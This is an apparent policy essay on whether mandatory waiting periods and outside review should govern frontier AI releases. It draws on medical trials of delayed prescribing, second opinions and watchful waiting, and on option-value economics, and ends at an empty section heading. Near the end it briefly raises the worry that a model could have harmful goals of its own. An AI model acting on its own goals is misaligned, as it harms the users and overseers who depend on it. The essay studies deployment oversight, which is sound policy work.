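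All of this research concerns defaults that people can easily override. It applies fairly directly to a company that holds each model for 30 days unless a committee votes otherwise. Amodei's proposed law is different, because a company could not vote to skip the 60 to 90 day wait. The weak effect of nudges is not evidence that such a law would fail. Its success would depend on enforcement and on what people do with the time.

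### Changed defaults in medicine

Doctors have a form of waiting rule for coughs, sore throats and ear infections, most of which clear up without treatment. In delayed prescribing, the doctor gives the patient an antibiotic prescription but advises waiting at least 48 hours before using it, in case the symptoms settle.

Twelve trials with nearly 4,000 patients have compared delayed antibiotic prescribing with other approaches. About 93 percent of patients told to start immediately took antibiotics, against 30 percent of those told to wait. Immediate treatment eased sore throats and ear infections slightly more, but complication rates did not differ. Satisfaction was 91 percent with immediate treatment and 86 percent with delay. *Delayed antibiotic prescribing for respiratory tract infections*, an analysis of individual records from 55,682 patients, found no difference in symptom severity.

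Refusing a prescription outright reduced antibiotic use even more than delaying it. In the trials that compared the two, 13 percent of patients who got no prescription took antibiotics, against 27 percent of those with a delayed one. Satisfaction was a little lower after a refusal, at 82 percent against 87 percent.

Delaying an antibiotic prescription changes what patients do largely because they get better and no longer want the drug. An AI company's reasons for deploying a model do not fade in the same way. After two weeks the model is still useful, rivals are closer and the staff are more impatient, so the company will probably still want to deploy it unless testing reveals a problem. The antibiotic trials show that people will accept a delay, but they are poor evidence that a delay alone would change a developer's mind.

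*The 2023 Garrod Lecture*, a review of antibiotic use by family doctors, recommends delayed prescriptions mainly for uncertain cases and for patients who press hard for a drug. It recommends immediate antibiotics for the few patients who are very unwell or at higher risk, and no antibiotics where the likely benefit is low. A similar rule for AI would let developers deploy plainly harmless models without waiting and require a wait for models whose test results are unclear.

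Electronic prescribing gives a cleaner test of a default, because only one number on the screen changes. In *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults*, Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues (2021) randomised 32 primary care clinics and four emergency departments in New York. At half the sites, the software filled in 10 tablets whenever a doctor prescribed a new opioid painkiller. At the others, it kept the old setting, typically 30 tablets or a blank. Doctors could still enter any number.

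| Share of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Sites with the new default** | 38.3% | 54.1% |
| **Sites with the old settings** | 28.4% | 36.0% |

After adjusting for differences between the sites, Bachhuber and colleagues estimated the effect at 7.6 percentage points and about two fewer tablets per prescription. Patients did not come back for significantly more prescriptions or hospital care. At the sites with the new default, doctors still prescribed more than 10 tablets 46 percent of the time.

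Some defaults have had much larger effects. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records*, a review of hospital studies, describes one hospital that wanted doctors to order a platelet count after each platelet transfusion. When the software included the test by default, orders rose from 7 percent of patients to 59.4 percent. When the researchers switched the default back, orders fell to 7.5 percent. Doctors had apparently left the box as they found it, rather than becoming convinced that the test was worthwhile. That is easier to do with a routine blood test than with a decision the doctor cares about.

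### Calling in another team by default

A company could also make outside review the default, so that it happens unless someone objects. Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer*, tested a similar default in 15 cancer clinics in Tennessee. Palliative care teams treat pain and other symptoms and help patients decide how much further treatment they want. Oncologists often refer patients to them late or never.

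In seven of the clinics, software identified patients with advanced cancer and notified the oncologist that a referral would go ahead. The oncologist had 48 hours to opt out and was asked for a reason. Unless the oncologist opted out, a nurse phoned the patient and offered a visit. The oncologists opted out for about one patient in ten, and 44 percent of patients saw the palliative team, compared with 8 percent in the other clinics. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, reports a similar result from a trial among seriously ill hospital patients, where a default order raised the consultation rate from 16.6 to 43.9 percent.

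More consultation did not reliably improve results. In the Tennessee trial, fewer of the patients who died had received cancer drugs in their last two weeks (6.5 percent versus 16.1 percent), but surviving patients reported no better quality of life. In the hospital trial, patients stayed about as long either way. An AI company could likewise report many more outside reviews without having made any model safer.

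The oncologists also gave up little by letting the referral go ahead, since they kept their patients and could continue treatment. A developer whose model goes to outside reviewers may lose weeks of sales, so it would have a much stronger reason to opt out.

### A compulsory second opinion before a caesarean

*Mandatory second opinion to reduce rates of unnecessary caesarean sections* (Althabe, Belizan and colleagues, 2004) reports the closest test of a required second opinion, a trial in Latin America, where caesarean rates were among the highest in the world. The researchers paired 36 hospitals in Argentina, Brazil, Cuba, Guatemala and Mexico and randomly chose one of each pair to adopt the policy. Thirty-four hospitals completed the trial, with 149,276 births in total.

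London, in *Hospitals with Second Opinion Policy Perform Fewer Cesarean Sections*, describes how the policy worked.

1. A doctor decided that a woman needed a caesarean that was not an emergency.
2. Before operating, the doctor had to consult another doctor of equal or higher standing.
3. The second doctor applied written guidelines based on research and discussed the case with the first.
4. The first doctor made the final decision.

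The researchers compared the six months before the policy with the six months after it began. The caesarean rate fell by 7.3 percent relative to the comparison hospitals (plausible range 0.2 to 14.5 percent), less than the 25 percent they had hoped for. Caesareans during labour fell by 12.6 percent, while planned ones hardly changed. *Maternity service organisational interventions that aim to reduce caesarean section*, a later review, puts the overall reduction at 1.9 percentage points, from a starting rate of about 26 percent of births.

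The policy appeared safe. Neither deaths among mothers and babies nor admissions to intensive care differed detectably between the groups, and women were equally satisfied. But *Preventing unnecessary caesarean sections* (Porter and Bhattacharya, 2004), a commentary in the same issue of *The Lancet*, called the benefit marginal.

It is unclear how the policy achieved even this much. The second doctor agreed with the first 96 percent of the time, and the consultation changed only 2 percent of decisions. Two percent of a 26 percent caesarean rate is about half a percentage point, which leaves most of the 1.9-point fall unexplained. Doctors may have stopped proposing operations that they would have had to justify to a colleague. Chance could also explain the fall, given how wide the range is. The hospitals with the policy also started with a higher rate of caesareans during labour than the others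 (17 percent against 15 percent), so their rate may have had further to fall.

If doctors did hold back because they expected a review, counting only the decisions that reviewers overturn understates the effect of review. Similarly, an engineer at an AI company who knows that an outsider will read the test results might fix a weak safeguard before anyone asks.

Of the doctors in the trial whose hospitals had tried the policy, 87 percent thought it feasible in public hospitals, but only 41 percent thought it feasible in private ones. London gives no reasons for the difference, but it may be because private doctors have more money and more personal relationships at stake in each decision. AI companies are more like private hospitals in that respect.

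### When the second doctor disagrees

Second opinions produce far more disagreement in other settings. *Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals* (2017) examined 286 patients whom primary care clinicians had referred to the Mayo Clinic. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *20 percent of patients with serious conditions are first misdiagnosed study says* reports that the final diagnosis was distinctly different from the first in 21 percent of cases and the same in only 12 percent. In the rest, the clinic's doctors mostly refined the original diagnosis. James Naessens, one of the researchers, warned that these cases were unusually difficult and that ordinary visits to a doctor would not go wrong 20 percent of the time.

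It is tempting to read the 21 percent as the first doctors' error rate, but a changed diagnosis shows only that two doctors disagreed. Imagine two equally good doctors who each choose correctly between two possible diagnoses 80 percent of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated. One will be right and the other wrong in this share of cases:

(0.8 × 0.2) + (0.2 × 0.8) = 32 percent

In half of those cases, the second doctor is the one who is wrong. Specialists should do better, since they have more experience and more test results, and there has been more time for signs of the disease to appear. To measure how much better they do, researchers need an independent way to find out what the patient had.

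*Clinical value of second opinions in oncology* (Lipitz-Snyderman, Chimonas and colleagues, 2023) assessed whether the changes were improvements for 120 patients who had sought second opinions at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York. In 42 cases, the study's reviewers expected the new treatment plan to be better for the patient. Nine of these patients went from treatment to observation, and 21 had less surgery or none, while six had more. That looks like a correction of action bias, but the reviewers worked at the same centre as the doctors who gave the second opinions, and they estimated how patients would fare without checking what happened to them. The wait also harmed one patient, whose tumour bled before treatment began and who needed a transfusion.

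Second opinions do not always favour restraint. Jahanzeb (2026), in *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology*, cites an American survey of men with prostate cancer. Urologists recommended surgery to 71 percent of the men at the first opinion and 91 percent at the second, including men at low risk. A second surgeon may share the first one's habits. Dutch cancer specialists said in interviews that they kept quiet about minor disagreements to protect their relationship with the referring doctor.

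An AI company that wants a check on its haste would therefore gain little from consulting a similar company or an evaluator that cannot risk annoying it.

### Who gives AI companies a second opinion?

AI companies have begun to use several kinds of reviewer. The most useful things to know about each are whether it is independent, whether it sees the same evidence as the company and whether it can stop a release.

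**Embedded evaluators** work inside the company. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given "employee-like access" to its models to outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio (a nonprofit that works on biological threats) and Accenture (a large consulting firm). This arrangement provides the best evidence because evaluators can see a model during development, when some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened, and can notice which tests the staff decided not to run. The UK's AI Security Institute did not have that advantage with GPT-5.5.

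The evaluators' independence is less secure. Anthropic chose them and presumably could end the arrangement, so they have the same reason as the Dutch specialists to soften a criticism. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has more to gain from new models than a nonprofit does. Johnson doesn't mention any power to stop a release. Without that power, the evaluators resemble the second doctors in the caesarean trial, who could disagree with the first doctor but could not overrule the decision.

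**Independent auditors**, such as those six companies have promised to hire, check whether a company has followed its own rules or the law. Annual audits, which Illinois will require, will cover many decisions only after the company has carried them out, so they are more like a hospital's later review of its surgeries than a second opinion before surgery. They could still make staff more careful, provided staff expect the auditor to examine their case and publish the findings.

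**Sign-off by a second body** can come from inside or outside the company. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group sees the company's evidence, but it is not independent and can only advise. Amodei would give a federal centre the power to call pauses. That centre could be independent and able to stop a model, but it would need legal access to the same evidence and enough experts to interpret it.

| Reviewer | Independent? | Sees the same evidence? | Can stop a release? |
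|---|---|---|---|
| Second doctor in the caesarean trial | Partly | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Partly; Anthropic controls their access | Mostly | No announced power |
| Outside auditors | Partly; the company hires them | Often only afterwards | Usually not |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | No | Yes | No; leaders decide |
| Amodei's proposed federal centre | Yes | Only with legal access | Yes |

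Embedded evaluators would have more influence if they could publish their disagreement without the company's permission. A company that released a model over a public objection would have to explain its decision to customers, regulators and possibly a court. The right to publish stops short of a veto, which would give evaluators the same reason drug regulators have to say no too often.

### How waiting rules fail

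Exceptions can become routine. In the caesarean trial, doctors skipped the required consultation in 12 percent of the operations it covered, even with researchers watching. Delayed antibiotics have the same weakness, as Sievert, Gross and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using a decision support tool to reduce inappropriate antibiotic use*, because the strategy fails when patients start the drug at once. At an AI company, the most likely exceptions are for safety research and urgent fixes. Both are reasonable, but the company could easily apply them too broadly. It could ask for a written reason for each exception, as the Tennessee clinics did, and publish how often it made one. If half of its models left the hold early, outsiders would know that the hold was not the default in practice.

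Staff can also waste the waiting period or spend it preparing for the launch. A company might finish a model on the first of the month, have to hold it until the fifteenth, and use the time to write the announcement, book computing power and tell customers the date. If a tester then reports a problem on the twelfth, delaying the launch would disrupt everyone's plans. By that point, staff already treat release as the default, even though the written rule favours waiting. A company could reduce this risk by not setting a launch date until the testers have reported.

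Strong preferences are the biggest obstacle to changing decisions through defaults. *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults* describes an emergency department and surgical service whose software stopped suggesting 20 opioid tablets, so prescribers had to choose a number. Overall, they prescribed 15 percent fewer tablets per prescription, but the number did not change significantly among surgical residents. The residents may have grown used to prescribing 20, or their patients may have needed that many.

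Financial incentives can also make a pause less effective. Fernainy, Frederickson and Menendez (2026), in *Cognitive biases in shoulder surgery decision-making*, recommend that surgical teams stop before booking an operation and consider doing nothing. They also observe that hospitals often measure and pay surgeons by what they do, which rewards operating. A surgeon can go through the checklist sincerely and still have the same reasons to operate.

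AI companies have stronger preferences than any doctor in these trials because they have so much money and such a short lead at stake. A default that a committee can override will probably have little effect on a major release, though it might change smaller decisions that nobody had thought hard about. To restrain itself on the largest decisions, a company would have to give the override power to someone who does not share its preferences.

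### A trial for AI companies

Frontier releases are too rare for an ordinary experiment to test whether outside review changes deployment decisions. Suppose a company now changes or delays 20 percent of its planned deployments after its own safety checks, and an outside review raises this to 30 percent. Researchers would need about 290 deployments with the review and 290 without it for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If the review raised the figure only to 22 percent, they would need about 6,500 in each group.

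Several companies together might reach the smaller number by including minor updates, new tools for existing models and decisions to give access to more staff. They could randomly assign each case to the usual process, to a 14-day hold that managers can override with a written reason, or to the same hold with an outside review. Teams would need to know their assignment before they began preparing, because otherwise the trial would miss any problems they fixed in anticipation. Testers who did not know the assignments would then look for faults in what the companies had deployed. Comparing the two groups with holds would show what effect the outside review had beyond that of the hold alone.

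Such a trial would say little about flagship models, where the pressure to release is greatest. For those, companies could keep a record that outsiders can check:

1. Before the review, the company writes down its planned release date, its safeguards and its estimate of the risk.
2. The reviewer sees the same evidence and files a separate recommendation before discussing the case with the company.
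3. The company records its decision and its reasons.
4. Six months later, a third party compares both forecasts with the incidents and faults that have come to light.

A few years of such records from several companies would cover dozens of releases. If companies usually released models unchanged despite reviewers' objections, and later faults proved the reviewers right, there would be a good case for giving reviewers a veto. If companies usually acted on the objections, a veto would add little. If reviewers almost never objected, the records of later faults would help show whether the models had been safe or the reviewers too agreeable.

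## When waiting has been better for patients, and when worse

Persuading people to wait helps only if waiting leads to better results. Doctors have tested this by randomly assigning patients with the same condition to early treatment or to waiting. In three of the five trials below, the patients who waited did about as well as those treated early. In the other two, on HIV and aortic stenosis, they did worse.

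| Condition | Patients | Follow-up | Main outcome | Waiting | Early treatment | Waiting patients who had treatment in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localised prostate cancer | 1,643 | 15 years | Death from prostate cancer | 3.1% | 2.2% (surgery), 2.9% (radiotherapy) | 61% |
| Groin hernia with few symptoms | 720 | 2 years | Pain that limits activity | 5.1% | 2.2% | 23% at 2 years, about 68% at 10 |
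| Low-risk abnormal cells in the milk ducts | 995 | 2 years | Invasive cancer in the same breast | 4.2% | 5.9% | 17% so far |
| Early HIV infection | 4,684 | 3 years | Serious illness or death | 4.1% | 1.8% | About half by 2015, nearly all later |
| Severe aortic stenosis without symptoms | 901 | 3.8 years | Death, stroke or unplanned hospital admission | 45.3% | 26.8% | 87% |

### Where waiting did about as well

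Prostate cancer often grows so slowly that a man dies of something else first, and treatment can leave him incontinent or impotent. Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues (2023) reported 15 years of results from ProtecT, a British trial that compared monitoring with surgery and radiotherapy. Clinics regularly measured the monitored men's PSA, a protein in the blood that tends to rise as the cancer grows. A rise of 50 percent within a year prompted a review, as did any concern from the patient or doctor.

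About 3 percent of the men died of prostate cancer, with no significant difference between the groups. But the cancer spread in 9.4 percent of the monitored men, compared with 4.7 and 5.0 percent in the other groups. For every 100 men who had monitoring instead of surgery, about 29 more avoided both surgery and radiotherapy, and about five more had cancer that spread.

There were too few deaths in the trial to rule out a real difference in survival. The results are compatible with surgery cutting deaths from prostate cancer by two-thirds or raising them by a third. The figures for spread may also overstate the risk for men who choose monitoring today. The review *From Radical Treatment to Structured Active Surveillance* notes that ProtecT relied mainly on PSA and lacked modern MRI scans, and that more than a third of its patients turned out to have intermediate or high-risk disease.

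Some of the monitored men may have acted too soon. About 30 percent had surgery or radiotherapy within three years, often without any sign that the cancer had progressed. Hamdy and colleagues think the likely reason was anxiety among the men or their doctors. The men had some reason to worry. *Strategies adopted by men to deal with uncertainty and anxiety* reports that staff had told them the cancer might progress unnoticed and that they could miss the chance of a cure.

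Groin hernias, in which gut or fat bulges through the muscle wall, are a simpler case. Surgeons used to repair even painless ones for fear that the wall would trap a loop of bowel. In 2006, Robert Fitzgibbons and colleagues reported on a trial that compared surgery with waiting in 720 men who had few or no symptoms. After two years, the difference in pain between the groups was small enough to be due to chance, and only one man who waited had had a trapped hernia.

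The researchers then followed 254 of the waiting men for up to 11.5 years. They estimated that 68 percent had a repair within ten years, usually because of pain. Three needed emergency surgery, and none died from it. Waiting therefore postponed most operations and prevented about a third. Both have some value, because *Operative versus conservative management for inguinal hernia* reports that up to 12 percent of repairs lead to chronic groin pain.

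*A Complicated Case of Strangulated Inguinal Hernia of the Sigmoid Colon*, a report on a single patient, is less reassuring. It cites reviews in which 79 percent of patients who waited eventually had surgery and 24 percent had serious complications. That complication rate is hard to reconcile with three emergencies among 254 men.

The evidence for waiting is newest and weakest for ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells are confined to the milk ducts of the breast. Some cases become invasive cancer, but many never do. An American trial called COMET compared monitoring with standard care (surgery and sometimes radiotherapy). *Imaging Ductal Carcinoma In Situ in the Era of De-Escalation* reports that after two years, slightly fewer of the monitored women had invasive cancer.

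The two groups' treatment was more alike than the researchers had planned. Most women in both took hormone-blocking drugs, and only 56 percent of those assigned to standard care had surgery. Surgeons also find invasive cancers that were already present, so the monitored women may have some that are still undetected. *COMETgazing* (Thorat, 2025) suggests that some of these cancers would never cause harm.

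Two years is also too short to judge. Thorat cites an earlier trial in which invasive cancer took a median of 4.9 years to develop in women who had no further treatment after surgery. In LORETTA, a Japanese trial, women took the drug tamoxifen instead of having surgery. The researchers estimated that 9.8 percent would develop invasive cancer within five years, above the 7 percent limit they had set in advance.

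### Where waiting did worse

HIV destroys immune cells called CD4 cells. When the START trial began in 2009, doctors disagreed about whether to treat people who felt well and still had plenty of these cells. START enrolled people with more than 500 CD4 cells per microlitre of blood. Half started treatment immediately, and the others waited until their count fell below 350 or they developed an AIDS-related illness.

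In May 2015 the board overseeing the trial's data recommended treatment for everyone. By then, 96 people in the waiting group had died or become seriously ill, compared with 42 in the group treated early. *Long Term Benefits from Early Antiretroviral Therapy Initiation in HIV Infection* (Babiker, Lundgren and colleagues, 2022) reports that early treatment reduced the risk by 57 percent. About two-thirds of these illnesses and deaths occurred while the patient's CD4 count was still above 500, so doctors had no warning from the count even though they were monitoring it closely.

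Ramaswami, Nordwall and colleagues followed the participants for a median of nine years (*Early antiretroviral therapy and long-term cancer risk in HIV*, 2026). By the end of 2015, 45 people in the waiting group had developed cancer, compared with 15 in the group that started immediately. Once nearly everyone was taking the drugs, 39 more people in the waiting group and 27 more in the immediate group developed cancer, a smaller gap that could be due to chance. Late treatment seems to have worked fairly well from then on, but it could not undo the cancers people had already developed while waiting.

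The result is less clear for aortic stenosis, a stiffening and narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. Once severe stenosis causes symptoms, median survival without treatment is only three years, but doctors have traditionally waited for symptoms before replacing the valve. The EARLY TAVR trial compared waiting with prompt replacement through an artery in the leg. Edwards Lifesciences, which makes the replacement valve, funded the trial.

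Hospital admissions account for most of the difference between the groups. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Evaluation of TAVR Compared to Surveillance* (2024), 41.7 percent of the patients who waited had an unplanned admission, compared with 20.9 percent of those who did not wait. Death rates were similar, at 9.2 percent with waiting and 8.4 percent without. Strokes were somewhat more common with waiting, at 6.7 percent compared with 4.2 percent.

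*Early Intervention vs Conservative Management in Severe Asymptomatic Aortic Stenosis* (Dayan, Marin-Cuartas and colleagues, 2025) explains that the trial's definition of an unplanned admission inflated this difference. About a quarter of the waiting patients had a valve replacement within six months, and the trial counted each of these as an unplanned admission. Watchful waiting is supposed to lead to treatment when symptoms appear, but here that counted as a bad outcome.

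Dayan and colleagues also doubt that all these patients needed a new valve so soon. Of the 116 who had an early replacement, only five had a marked fall in the heart's pumping ability and two had a threefold rise in a blood marker of heart strain. The review suggests that "subtraction anxiety" contributed, meaning that patients and doctors who know they are forgoing an available treatment become more alert to symptoms. Similarly, staff at an AI company who know that a finished model is sitting unused might come to see any minor setback as a reason to deploy it.

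Waiting was still risky for some patients, because the disease can worsen suddenly. In *Age and Procedural Timing for Asymptomatic Severe Aortic Stenosis*, Goel, Lindman and colleagues (2026) found that even in the youngest group, aged 65 to 69, about a third of those who waited had acute or advanced symptoms by the time they got a new valve. *Outcomes of Early vs Delayed Aortic Valve Replacement* estimates that patients with such symptoms had about twice the risk of death, stroke or admission for heart failure as those treated early. That comparison leaves out patients who waited without developing these symptoms, so it overstates the average harm of waiting.

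Three smaller trials of early valve replacement had mixed results. In the Korean RECOVERY trial, 7 percent of patients died after early surgery and 21 percent after waiting, and the benefit lasted ten years, as Neale reports in *Benefits of Early SAVR for Asymptomatic Aortic Stenosis Persist a Decade On*. The AVATAR trial also found fewer deaths with early surgery, but EVOLVED found no difference.

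Dayan and colleagues suspect that the quality of monitoring explains part of this, though they admit that this explanation is speculative. RECOVERY required regular heart scans for only four years, and the estimated share of waiting patients who had died rose from 10 percent at six years to 32 percent at eight. In their review, Dayan and colleagues conclude that waiting is reasonable only with close follow-up.

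### Four conditions that favour waiting

If every patient has early treatment, every patient bears its side effects. With waiting, some never need the treatment, but those who do may fare worse for having it late. As a rough approximation, waiting is better when:

share never treated × harm of treatment > share treated later × extra harm from delay

In ProtecT, 39 percent of the monitored men never had surgery or radiotherapy, and 61 percent did, so waiting was better if the treatment did at least 1.6 times as much harm as the delay (61 / 39). In EARLY TAVR, only 13 percent of the waiting patients went without a new valve, so for waiting to be better, the treatment would have had to do 6.7 times as much harm as the delay. The formula leaves out the value of postponing side effects, which matters to a man who gains ten years of normal bladder control. It also leaves out people whom the disease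 harms before they get any treatment, as happened in START.

Four conditions make waiting more attractive:

- The problem worsens slowly, so fewer patients need treatment.
- Monitoring catches the change in time.
- Late treatment still works.
- Early treatment does real harm.

| | Worsens slowly? | Monitoring catches it? | Late treatment works? | Early treatment does real harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
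| **Prostate cancer** | Usually | Partly; more cancers spread | About as well for survival | Yes |
| **Hernia** | Yes | Yes, mostly through pain | Yes | Yes |
| **DCIS** | Often, but follow-up is short | Not yet known | Not yet known | Yes |
| **HIV** | CD4 count falls slowly, but illness can come early | No | Fairly well, but too late for some | Little |
| **Aortic stenosis** | Often not; half of replacements came within 11 months | Partly; some patients worsened suddenly | Usually, but less well after acute symptoms | Little; about 1% died within 30 days |

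The clearest difference between the trials where waiting worked well and those where it did not is how much harm early treatment did. Surgery for prostate cancer, hernias and DCIS can cause lasting problems in people who might never have needed it, whereas HIV drugs and new heart valves did relatively little harm during the trials. Waiting is also not always the worse choice when monitoring fails. Monitoring missed some prostate cancers that were spreading, but early treatment did not clearly save lives.

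Whether a treatment can be undone is not enough to tell doctors whether waiting is better. Surgeons cannot restore a removed prostate or easily take out a new heart valve, yet waiting worked well for prostate cancer and badly for aortic stenosis.

Five trials are too few to test four conditions, especially when the conditions come from those same trials. The conditions are best used as a checklist before waiting.

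### Is deployment the treatment?

Supporters of a waiting rule compare deployment to treatment. In this comparison, the disease is the problem the model would help solve, such as undiagnosed cancer or flaws in a hospital's software, and the side effects are the harms the model might cause. Monitoring means tracking the problem so that the company can deploy the model if the problem gets worse.

Opponents of a waiting rule can reverse the comparison by treating a possible fault in the model as the disease and withholding the model as the treatment. This treatment also has side effects, because people lose the model's benefits. Releasing the model and watching for trouble would then correspond to watchful waiting, and a 60-day hold to early surgery. The good record of watchful waiting in medicine therefore doesn't support a waiting rule until someone shows that deployment is a better match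 for treatment than withholding is.

The reversed comparison doesn't always favour release. Releasing a model and monitoring it would be safe only if any harm developed slowly, the developer noticed it in time, and withdrawing the model could still stop it. In START, most of the harm came while the number doctors were monitoring still looked healthy. A company that monitors only reports of misuse could similarly miss a model that is leaving security holes in the code it writes.

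If deployment is the treatment, the answers depend on what the model is for:

- **How fast the problem worsens.** A law firm that wants a better drafting assistant loses little by waiting 60 days. A hospital whose software has a flaw that criminals have already found is in more danger every week.
- **Whether anyone would notice.** A company can see when a competitor launches a similar model or when attacks on its customers increase. It has no comparable way to count the patients whom the model would have helped.
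- **Whether late deployment still works.** A model that helps to find a drug two months late can still help future patients. A model that finds a software flaw after the break-in can prevent only the next one.
- **How much harm early deployment does.** The trials help least with this question. Doctors knew that prostate surgery often causes incontinence, whereas people who want AI companies to wait are mostly worried about disasters that have not happened yet.

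Monitoring spared 39 percent of the men in ProtecT from treatment altogether, but AI companies eventually deploy nearly every frontier model in some form. If a company waited 60 days before deploying each model, and neither the model nor the world around it changed in that time, the left side of the formula would be zero. Society would go without the model's benefits for 60 days and then face the same harm.

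Postponing an AI release isn't valuable in itself the way postponing prostate surgery is for a patient. A waiting rule for AI therefore has to make late deployment safer than early deployment, by giving testers time to find faults or hospitals time to strengthen their defences. In a few cases, a company might decide not to release the model at all, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Who bears the risk and who learns from the wait

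Patients bear the risks of their own choices, so each can choose differently. One man with prostate cancer may accept a higher chance of spread to avoid incontinence, while another with the same test results may choose surgery, and both may be right. A developer makes one choice for millions of people who have no say in it, and that choice cannot suit them all.

Deploying frontier AI affects people who have no say in the decision, which seems to call for more caution than a patient would need. But the people who lose from a delay have no say either. The decision's effect on others is a reason for someone other than the developer to make it, but doesn't show whether they should choose to wait.

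HIV is a partial exception to the rule that patients bear their own risks, because a person without treatment can infect a partner, while effective treatment prevents transmission. *Impact of early antiretroviral treatment on sexual behaviour* therefore examined sex without condoms among START's participants, including with partners who did not have HIV. The risk to other people was a further reason to treat HIV early.

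A doctor who delays hernia surgery gets new evidence if the hernia starts to hurt, but a developer who holds back a model learns nothing more about it unless someone tests it. Even tests can miss faults that appear only in use, as they did with OpenAI's long-task model. Banning all use of that model would have prevented the failures, but it would also have kept anyone from discovering the faults. Supervised use by a small group is therefore closer to medical monitoring than a complete hold is.

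Finally, doctors can treat some patients and not others. The ProtecT trial could therefore compare 545 men assigned to monitoring with 553 assigned to surgery, and no single decision put all of them at risk. When a company releases a model to everyone, no similar group is left without it, so it is hard to tell what the release caused. A fault also reaches every user at the same time.

The trials measure average results, which are a poor guide to rare disasters. If one release in 100 caused a catastrophe, a company would have an 82 percent chance of making 20 releases without one (0.99^20), so a clean record would be weak evidence of safety. Medical researchers can enrol more patients to look for a rare side effect, but there are too few frontier releases to do the same.

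### Publishing the weights or starting with 50 hospitals

If a company trained a model that was unusually good at finding software flaws, it could publish the weights, or it could keep the model on its own servers and give the security teams of 50 hospitals access for 30 days.

The case for waiting is strong if the company plans to publish the weights. Any harm could be serious and hard to stop. Most of the benefits would still be available two months later, and people could use older open models in the meantime. Waiting would help only if the company used the time to test what the model can do without its safeguards, since some users will try to remove them.

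The hospitals have much more to lose from waiting. Attackers may find the same flaws first, and a late warning cannot undo a theft of patient records. The possible harm from the launch is smaller, because the company chooses the users and can cut off their access. The company would also learn how the model performs in real hospitals.

The comparison gives the same answers if the disease is instead a possible fault in the model. Releasing the weights and watching for trouble would be a poor choice because the company could not withdraw them when trouble appeared. Watching for trouble after the hospital launch would be much safer because withdrawing the model would still prevent most further harm.

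The answer for the hospitals could change if the main worry were that the model had harmful goals of its own, because choosing trustworthy users would not remove that danger. The company would then need good evidence from its own tests before even a small launch. But if the main worry were misuse, requiring the same wait for both plans would delay help to the hospitals without making published weights any easier to recall.

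## How much a wait can teach

Economists have worked out when waiting to learn more is worth losing the benefits of acting now. For a frontier model, the answer depends heavily on how quickly testing finds serious flaws.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained why waiting can be valuable in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). A government that lets a company build on wild land can never get that land back, but if it waits a year, it can still allow the building then, when it may know more about what the land is worth. Arrow and Fisher showed that a planner who compares only the average benefits of building and preserving will build too readily, even if the planner does not mind risk. Claude Henry reached the same conclusion that year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* and called it the irreversibility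 effect.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In one of their examples, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 now. Next year the price will either rise to $300 or fall to $100, with equal chances, and stay there. At 10 percent interest, the two plans are worth:

build now: 2,200 − 1,600 = $600

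wait a year, then build only if the price rises: 0.5 × (3,300 − 1,600) / 1.1 ≈ $773

The owner who waits loses a year of sales but avoids building a factory that loses money.

If the owner learned nothing about the price during the year, waiting would only postpone the same gamble and lower its value to $545 (600 / 1.1). Learning the price would also be worthless to an owner who would build regardless. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) cites a warning from management research that a delay counts as an option only if it ends in a meaningful decision. A company that would keep to its announced launch date whatever the testers found gets no option value from a 60-day hold.

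Waiting would also be pointless if the owner could sell the factory back at full price. Nobody can recall published weights, so they resemble the wild land much more than a hosted model does.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has a probability *p* of containing a serious flaw, which would do harm *H* if the company released it. Testing finds flaws at a rate of *k* a day, and each day of use is worth *b*. If the company waits *T* days before release, its expected gain is:

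gain = *pH*(1 − e^(−*kT*)) − *bT*

The first term is the harm that testing prevents, and the second is the benefit that users lose. The company should keep testing for as long as another day of it prevents more harm than a day of use is worth. That gives:

best wait = ln(*pHk* / *b*) / *k*, or zero if *pHk* is below *b*

Suppose the chance of a flaw is 2 percent and testing finds half of all flaws within 60 days, so *k* is about 0.0116. With *b* set to 1, losses are measured in days of benefit. Waiting at all is worthwhile only if the flaw would do harm equal to more than about 4,330 days of benefit, and a 60-day wait is better than immediate release only if the harm would exceed 6,000 days.

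| Harm from the flaw (days of benefit) | Best wait | Gain from the best wait | Gain from a 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | None | 0 | −20 |
| 5,000 | 12 days | 1 | −10 |
| 10,000 | 72 days | 41 | 40 |
| 100,000 | 272 days | About 1,640 | 940 |

A 60-day rule is close to ideal in the third row. In the first two it does more harm than good, and in the last it ends far too soon. Legislators would have to choose the number of days without knowing which row a model belonged in, partly because the benefit of a day's use is hard to estimate.

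The speed of testing matters as much as the size of the harm. If the harm stays at 10,000 days of benefit but testing finds half of all flaws in 10 days instead of 60, the best wait falls to 38 days and its gain rises from 41 to 148 days of benefit. If testing needs more than 139 days to find half of the flaws, the company should not wait at all. A shorter wait can therefore be right either because testing is very fast or because it is very slow. With no testing, *k* is zero and the company loses *b* for each day it waits.

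Several of the formula's assumptions make waiting look better than it is. The formula assumes that testing will eventually find every flaw. If tests could only ever find 60 percent of flaws, the best wait in the third row would drop from 72 days to 28. It also assumes that the company can fix any flaw it finds at no cost, that tests raise no false alarms, and that a released flaw always does its full harm. In practice, the developer of a hosted model might notice the harm and withdraw the model early.

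The formula also leaves out the time a wait gives hospitals and others to strengthen their defences, which favours waiting longer. It leaves out any harm the model does inside the company during the wait, too.

### Why an early month is worth more

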